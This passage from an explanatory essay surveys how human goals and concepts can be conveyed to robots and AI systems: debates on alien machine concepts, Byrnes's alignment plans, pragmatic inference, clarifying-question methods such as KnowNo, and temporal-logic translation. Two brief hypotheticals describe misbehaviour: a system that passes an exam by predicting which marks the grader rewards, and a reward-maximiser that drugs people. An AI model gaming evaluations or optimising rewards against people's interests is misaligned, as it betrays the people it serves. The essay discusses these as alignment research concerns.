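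Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than this reconstruction. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in a machine, but he expects larger differences in concepts that involve actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on how the thinker works. "Easy to understand" is one of these, since a machine may have nothing that corresponds to mental effort. A robot's concept of "easy to reach" could differ from its owner's in the same way, because it depends on the arm that does the reaching. Yudkowsky also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably give a system a chosen goal, even when a good translation exists.

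Several commenters replied that a capable system would have to model human concepts in any case. Lucius Bushnaq argued that values are a useful shortcut for predicting what people do. When someone objected that people's behaviour often contradicts the values they profess, Bushnaq answered that a good predictor would track both, just as knowing the right answer to a maths problem helps to predict students' mistakes. David Jilk added that a system with wholly alien concepts couldn't learn from human science books or manipulate people effectively, so it would take a long time to become dangerous.

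Wentworth replied by imagining a machine that simulates the world as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by working out which marks on the paper would lead the grader to award points, without ever using the concepts in the questions. No foreseeable computer could run this simulation, and real networks have to use simpler concepts partly because their computing power is limited. But the example shows that predicting people well doesn't prove that a system uses their concepts.

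Another commenter thought this made no practical difference, because such a machine could still predict whether a person would call something a company or a mug. Someone replied that this works as long as there is an actual person to predict. When nobody is present to judge, the machine must decide what people would accept by relying on whatever stand-in for a person it has learned, which may not resemble a person at all.

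A robot could model a human concept perfectly without having a goal that uses it. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes a system whose own goals use a concept from one that only keeps track of "quoted human concepts", meaning facts about how people use those concepts. For example, a robot could predict which kitchens its owner will call clean while its own goal was to keep as much of the floor empty as possible. For its goal to be a clean kitchen in the owner's sense, the robot must also choose its actions using the concept that predicts the owner's judgement.

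Robots already show a simpler version of this gap. Sometimes probes can read the requested item from a policy's internal states, but the arm takes the usual item instead. The policy is acting from habit rather than pursuing a competing goal, so the gap doesn't show that its concepts are alien.

### Where Byrnes stood in 2026

*My AGI safety research* (2025) describes two kinds of plan that Byrnes has considered since at least 2022. One is to select a concept the machine already has, such as human flourishing, as its goal. The other is to write something like human social instincts into the reward function, the part of the program that determines what is rewarded. Byrnes set out the second in detail in July 2026 and had by then become much more pessimistic about the first.

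He said he didn't know how to give a brain-like system a complicated goal described in words, such as what people would want if they knew more. In his view, a suitable goal has to be something like a single concept, or concrete, or easy to check against the facts. *Foom & Doom 2* gives a related reason not to expect too much from language, which is that programmers write reward functions in code.

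The newer plan would reward a system when people feel good and when they think well of the system. Byrnes fears that the first reward alone could lead a powerful system to strap everyone to heroin drips. The second is meant to counter this by making the system take pride in qualities such as honesty and respect for other people's wishes. Both rewards require the program to recognise when the system is thinking about a person's feelings, so somebody still has to find and label the internal states for human emotions. Byrnes leans towards using interpretability for this, which raises many of the same difficulties as the flourishing plan. If training keeps adjusting the system's desires to match the labels, the system may come to desire whatever triggers the labels, but if training stops, its desires may no longer suit a changed world.

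By these standards, a household instruction is a much easier target than human flourishing. "The red mug is on the shelf" is concrete, and anyone can check it by looking. "The kitchen is the way I like it" is harder because it combines many conditions, some of which the kitchen's owner may never have put into words.

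## What an instruction leaves unsaid, and how a robot can settle it

Even a plain household request leaves out much of what the speaker wants. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) illustrates this with the verb "cook". To obey "cook the potato in the microwave", a robot has to find the potato and put it in the microwave, two steps the speaker doesn't mention. "Cook an egg" leaves open whether to boil, scramble or fry it, and "cook dinner" also depends on who will eat and what they like.

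The running example has the same problem if there is a second mug on the table. "Put the mug on the shelf" could then mean moving either mug, and the speaker probably wants only one of them moved.

### How listeners work out the rest

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people work out what a speaker leaves unsaid by assuming that the speaker is cooperative. A cooperative speaker gives enough information, tells the truth, stays relevant and is clear. Listeners can therefore learn from what a speaker chose not to say. If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, Bob concludes that she didn't eat all of them, because otherwise she would have said "all". Grice called this kind of conclusion an *implicature*.

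The *rational speech act* model expresses this reasoning as arithmetic. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) describes its three steps. Suppose one mug is red and the other white, the speaker is equally likely to want either, and the only possible phrases are "the mug" and "the red mug".

1. A *literal listener*, L₀, uses only the dictionary meanings. "The mug" fits both mugs, so each gets a probability of 1/2. "The red mug" fits only one, which gets a probability of 1.
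2. A *speaker*, S₁, prefers phrases that lead the literal listener to the right mug: S₁(phrase | mug) ∝ L₀(mug | phrase)^β. The number β measures how carefully the speaker chooses words. With β = 1, someone who wants the red mug gives "the mug" a weight of 1/2 and "the red mug" a weight of 1, and so says "the mug" one time in three. Someone who wants the white mug always says "the mug".
3. A *pragmatic listener*, L₁, reasons backwards from the phrase: L₁(mug | phrase) ∝ S₁(phrase | mug) × P(mug). On hearing "the mug", this listener compares 1/3 for the red mug with 1 for the white one, and concludes that the speaker wants the white mug with a probability of 75%.

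With β = 3 the figure rises to 90%. But it falls to 50% if the speaker could also have said "the white mug", because then both mugs have an equally precise name. If the owner wants the red mug nine times out of ten, the comparison becomes 0.9 × 1/3 against 0.1 × 1, and the red mug becomes more likely, at 75%. A robot that is wrong about its owner's vocabulary or habits can therefore be confident in a mistaken conclusion, a risk that Sumers and colleagues also point out.

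### Saying what to do, or saying what matters

An instruction such as "Take the red one" picks out an action, while a description such as "Red ones are safe in the microwave" gives the robot a fact it can use to choose for itself. Sumers and colleagues asked when each form helps a listener more.

In their model, a listener repeatedly picks one of three mushrooms. A mushroom's reward is the sum of the values of its features, such as being green or spotted, and only the speaker knows these values. The speaker can see the first three mushrooms and says one thing before the listener starts. A literal listener who receives an instruction picks the named mushroom if it is there, and otherwise picks at random. One who receives a description learns the value of one feature and prefers or avoids mushrooms that have it. If the listener will make H choices, the usefulness of what the speaker says is

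U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

U_present is the expected reward from the first choice, and U_future is the average over later choices that the speaker can't foresee. With invented numbers, suppose the instruction "take the red one" is worth 1 for the present choice of mug but only 0.5 for later choices, when there may be no red mug. The description "red ones are safe" is worth 0.8 now, because several mugs may be red, and 0.9 later. For a single choice, the instruction is worth more, 1 to 0.8. Over four choices, the description has the higher average, 0.875 to 0.625.

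The simulations followed this pattern. Instructions were best for a single choice, although descriptions came close because three mushrooms are easy to tell apart by one feature. As H grew, the simulated speaker switched entirely to descriptions and eventually described a feature that was irrelevant to the first choice.

People did much the same in an online experiment, where 99 participants advised imaginary tourists who would visit one visible mushroom patch and zero, one or three unknown ones. They mostly gave instructions when there was only the visible patch, and descriptions otherwise. A pragmatic listener that had to infer both H and the feature values from their 2,772 messages earned an average of 0.94 on future choices, slightly more than one that knew the true H (0.93). Perfect choices would average 1.75 and random ones 0, so a single message earned the listener a little over half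 the perfect score. The participants also preferred true descriptions to exaggerated ones, even where exaggeration would have earned the tourists more.

The listener in the experiment was given the meaning of every word, but a robot has to learn those meanings. Most VLAs also learn from recordings paired with commands, so their training includes few examples of turning a statement like "red ones are safe" into a choice between mugs. A reasoning model that plans for a VLA is better suited to using such a statement.

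### Does alignment require language?

If language is so useful for conveying what people want, it may even be indispensable. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that linguistic communication is necessary for robust *value alignment*, meaning a close enough match between a machine's objectives and people's for the stakes involved. In slightly condensed form, the argument runs:

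1. When one party acts for another, problems arise mainly because one of them lacks information the other has.
2. Aligning a machine with people has the same structure.
3. Alignment is therefore mainly a problem of missing information.
4. Solving such a problem takes some way of transferring information, and harder cases need a richer one.
5. Language is a uniquely rich way of transferring information.
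6. Sufficiently demanding alignment therefore requires language.

The first premise comes from economics. A mechanic can sell a car owner unnecessary repairs because the owner doesn't know what the car needs. If the owner knew everything the mechanic knew, a suitable contract could make the mechanic do exactly what the owner wanted, even though the mechanic would rather earn more. Shared aims aren't enough if information is missing. Suppose one player picks a number, the other has to guess it, and both win only if the guess is right. They will usually lose, even though they want the same thing.

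However, a contract works only if someone can enforce it. People might know what a powerful machine is aiming at and still be unable to stop it. LaCroix accepts that contracts need adequate incentives and that the economic model is idealised. The premise has another weakness, because a robot can have the information it needs and still not act on it. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, the policies' internal states encoded the requested item while the arm took the usual one, so missing information was not the problem.

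The fifth premise also has a gap, because language could be the richest channel without being the only one that is rich enough. A machine could instead infer people's goals from their behaviour. LaCroix replies that many different goals fit the same behaviour, that people don't always act in their own best interests, and that watching them takes longer. These are good reasons to add language, but words are ambiguous too, as "the mug" shows. A device might also read thoughts directly. LaCroix answers that thoughts probably have a language-like structure, so reading them would count as linguistic communication. This reply saves the conclusion but makes it much less surprising, because it counts almost any flexible code as language, presumably including a goal that engineers select from a machine's own concepts.

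In a second argument, LaCroix compares objectives with the hand-written rules of early AI, which failed in situations their programmers had not foreseen. Modern networks learn flexible behaviour, but programmers still fix the objective in advance, and LaCroix thinks language could make the objective flexible too. LaCroix says neither argument is definitive.

If the conclusion is true and mastering language is as hard as building human-level AI, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested it may be, people could align a machine robustly only after building one they might not be able to control. In 2022, LaCroix did not think language models were linguistic, because they learn only correlations between forms. People still dispute whether these models' words refer to anything, but the models can discuss which mug someone wants, and building them did not require human-level AI.

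Even if these objections are right, language is still often the only practical way to warn a machine about something it has never encountered, such as a poisonous mushroom or a mug with metal trim. Recordings might be enough for putting one mug on one shelf.

### Asking a question

The simplest way to settle which mug the owner wants is to ask, but the model must first detect that the request is ambiguous. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models are overconfident in interpreting vague commands, and that clarifying questions brought the results closer to what users had in mind. The paper leaves robots that move in real surroundings to future work.

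In 2023, Ren, Dixit and colleagues, in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method that decides when to ask. Their example is "place the bowl in the microwave", with a plastic and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability. These probabilities can be badly wrong, so KnowNo corrects for them with a statistical technique called *conformal prediction*:

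1. Engineers collect N example situations and label the correct option in each.
2. For each example, they compute a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct option. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from low to high, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option is left, it acts. If several are left, it asks.

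With 19 examples and an error rate of 15%, q is the 17th-lowest score. Suppose it is 0.7, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the red mug 0.55 and the white mug 0.40, the robot keeps both and asks. If it gives them 0.90 and 0.05, the robot takes the red one. The method works because the score for a new situation of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 scores. At least 85% of the time it is among the lowest 17, which means the robot has kept the correct option. This guarantee holds even with a poor model, but the robot then asks more often.

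The guarantee holds on average over situations like the examples, so it may fail in a different kitchen. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples. Labeling them took 1.5 hours for single steps and about 4 hours for longer plans. The table shows results on real robots.

| Task | Success without help | Success with KnowNo | Trials in which the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's tastes | 38% | 74% | 92% |
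| Picking up and throwing away items in an office kitchen | 51% | 76% | 67% |

In the kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the task succeeded only 76% of the time. KnowNo can't catch failures in execution, because it assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. It also assumes that the robot has a correct list of the objects and that the person answers correctly.

Robots that ask in most trials would soon annoy people, although these trials were ambiguous by design. In *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that clarifications make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation and 11% of exchanges in which one person instructs another. They use Grice's principles to decide when a robot should keep quiet. It shouldn't ask whether to wash vegetables for a salad, because someone who wanted them unwashed would probably say so. It should ask which of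 two mugs to use for coffee, since that depends on taste. Obvious questions are more forgivable when they concern safety. Their data set pairs 1,000 ambiguous kitchen tasks with clear versions. KnowNo and two related methods performed poorly on it, probably because the models' probabilities are a poor measure of uncertainty. The tests used GPT-4 and older or smaller models, so newer ones may do better.

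Later work tries to make robots ask for help less often or at better times. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the planning model so that conformal prediction leaves fewer options, and reports fewer requests for help. *ProGAL-VLA* (2026) includes a test that penalises both asking unnecessarily and failing to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. The robot has to act on "pick up the blue block" but ask for clarification when "pick up the block" could refer to several blocks.

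In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) choose questions that are easy to answer as well as informative, because a wrong or unsure answer adds turns to the conversation. A question that divides four equally likely mugs into two pairs gives 1 bit of information if the answer is always right. If people get it wrong one time in five, it gives only 0.28 bits. An easier question that singles out one mug, such as "Is it the red one?", gives 0.81 bits if nobody gets it wrong.

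*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops KnowNo's assumption that every plan will work. The robot generates ten possible movements, a second network predicts what the cameras would show after each, and a vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words. Conformal prediction then narrows down a list of these descriptions plus "none of the above". If one outcome remains, the robot acts, and if several remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a physical correction and learns from it.

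The model also has to consider what the person might have meant before it judges the outcomes. A model told to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and shown only movements towards the right-hand hole, would tend to pick one of those movements. If it first considers that the person may be left-handed, it leaves some probability on "none of the above".

In a task of putting a cup in one of two bins, choosing among predicted outcomes without conformal prediction raised success by 45 points for clear instructions and 15 for ambiguous ones. Calibration and questions added 15 more points for the ambiguous ones. A person had to intervene in 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when the person decided when to step in. But Yuan and colleagues count a question as a single step, however long the answer takes, and tested only 20 instructions of each kind. The guarantee also holds only if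 the descriptions match what the movements would do. If the network predicts a cup in the wrong bin, the robot may ask a sensible question about an outcome that won't happen.

In *Ask-to-Clarify*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built question-asking into the robot's own model. When an instruction is ambiguous, such as "Give me the mug" with several mugs on the table, a planner with 2 billion weights asks questions until it can write a clear one, and a separate network then produces the movements. In 220 trials on 11 real tasks, the robot succeeded 82.7% of the time from ambiguous instructions, while π0 succeeded 79.1% of the time from clear ones. Giving the new robot clear instructions from the start made almost no difference to its success rate. The planner had learned from 1,150 synthetic dialogues about opening scenes from the same tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would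 ask questions in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Training a robot to move can also destroy its ability to ask clarifying questions. When Lin and colleagues let movement training change even part of the planner, it stopped resolving ambiguous requests and every trial failed, so they had to keep the planner's weights fixed.

A robot can sometimes work out what an instruction leaves unsaid without asking. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Affordance-Aware Interactive Decision-Making and Execution for Ambiguous Instructions*, describe a robot that responds to "I'm thirsty" by looking around for cups and drinks and reasoning about their uses. But it can't find out which of the available drinks the person would like just by looking.

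### Stating the interpretation first

A robot can say "I'll take the white mug" and give its owner a chance to object, instead of asking an open question. The owner only has to listen for a moment, and doesn't need to reply if the robot is right. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes policies that do something similar internally. One of them, InSpire, has to state where the target is relative to the robot before the robot moves.

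A robot that states an instruction correctly may still carry it out wrongly. The planner in *Ask-to-Clarify* writes out its interpretation, such as "put the apple on the plate", and the movement network receives a numerical version of it. When Lin and colleagues replaced the connection between the two with a simple average, the numerical versions for different fruits became more than 95% alike. The robot then failed every trial, but the planner was unchanged, so an owner who heard only its words would have had no warning.

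### Agreeing on what is there

A robot and a person looking at the same table may see different things. *Common ground* is the knowledge and beliefs that two people share and assume they share. In *Collaborative Language Grounding Toward Situated Human-Robot Dialogue*, Chai, Fang and colleagues (2016) studied how people build common ground when one of them sees poorly. A "director" saw a picture of household objects, while a "matcher" saw a crude version produced by a simple vision program. The director had to teach the matcher the objects' names.

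In one conversation, the director mentions a blue cup in the corner, and the matcher replies that it looks like a blue square. The director accepts "square" and uses it as a landmark for the yellow pepper underneath. Suggesting a phrase in this way is especially useful to a robot, because a robot that introduces "the blue square" has already linked the phrase to an object in its records. Once the person accepts the phrase, they can describe other things in relation to that object.

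The researchers tested programs on the recorded conversations. With 85% of the objects misrecognised, a program that used the spatial relations between objects still identified 66% of the misrecognised ones, over 27 percentage points more than without those relations. In a related test, using phrases that the matcher proposed and the director accepted added more than 18 points. Both figures come from pairs of people with simulated poor eyesight, so a robot talking to its owner might do better or worse.

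Clarifying an instruction through dialogue takes time. After nine turns, the pair in the example were still establishing which of four objects was the pepper. Common ground can save some time later. After "bring me the ceramic cup", a person can say "put the cup on the table" without causing confusion, even if there are other cups in the room. But two speakers can accept the same phrase while thinking of different objects, and they may not notice until the robot moves.

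### Translating the sentence into logic

The strictest approach translates the instruction into a formal language that a computer can check. Cohen, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding*, review translations into logic, planning languages and program code. *Linear temporal logic* suits instructions that cover a period of time. It adds the symbols ◇ ("at some point") and □ ("at every point from now on") to ordinary logic.

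A first attempt at "put the red mug on the shelf" might be

◇ on(mug1, shelf)

A robot would satisfy this formula even if it put the mug on the shelf and immediately took it down again. To require the mug to stay there, and to add "without tipping over the bowl", we need

◇□ on(mug1, shelf) ∧ □ ¬tipped(bowl)

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". Given a model of the robot and the room, software can check whether every possible run satisfies the formula. If one doesn't, the software can produce a counterexample, such as a run in which the arm hits the bowl on its way to the shelf. In some cases it can also construct a controller guaranteed to satisfy the formula within the model.

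The translation loses a lot. The formula sets no deadline, so a robot could satisfy it after any delay. It doesn't forbid chipping the mug or spilling coffee, though any person would know to avoid both. It omits why the owner wants the mug on the shelf, so a robot that finds the shelf full has no basis for choosing another place. The name mug1 also hides the original question of which mug the speaker meant, because the translator must already have answered it. This logic can express "every mug" only by listing the mugs, while first-order logic can express it without a list.

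Language models have made the translation much easier. According to Cohen and colleagues, models could translate clear goals into a planning language and fill in some missing details, but had trouble with numbers and spatial relations. Models that translated a goal and left the planning to a conventional program did better than models that planned by themselves.

Ordinary words can serve as a restricted language too. Lindes and Skiker had ChatGPT rewrite people's descriptions of a kitchen task as short commands for a simpler program. ChatGPT turned one paragraph into about thirty lines, and needed a second request to simplify "make right around corner of counter". It also shortened "cut a slice in the potato" to "cut potato", which omits that the person wanted a single slice. Lindes and Skiker report no measured success rates for their proposal.

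A robot can fail even when it receives a precise command. Lin and colleagues compared their robot with one in which a much larger model talked to the user and then issued commands such as pick_up(blue_block) to conventional software. The second robot succeeded in only 8.6% of trials, mainly because small errors in locating objects made the arm miss.

One advantage of a formula over a spoken restatement is that a separate program can test it after the arm has stopped. If a camera that the policy doesn't control finds the bowl on the shelf, the check fails, whatever the robot said it would do. The check won't catch the mistake if mug1 was the wrong mug, or if the camera's detector mistakes the bowl for a mug.
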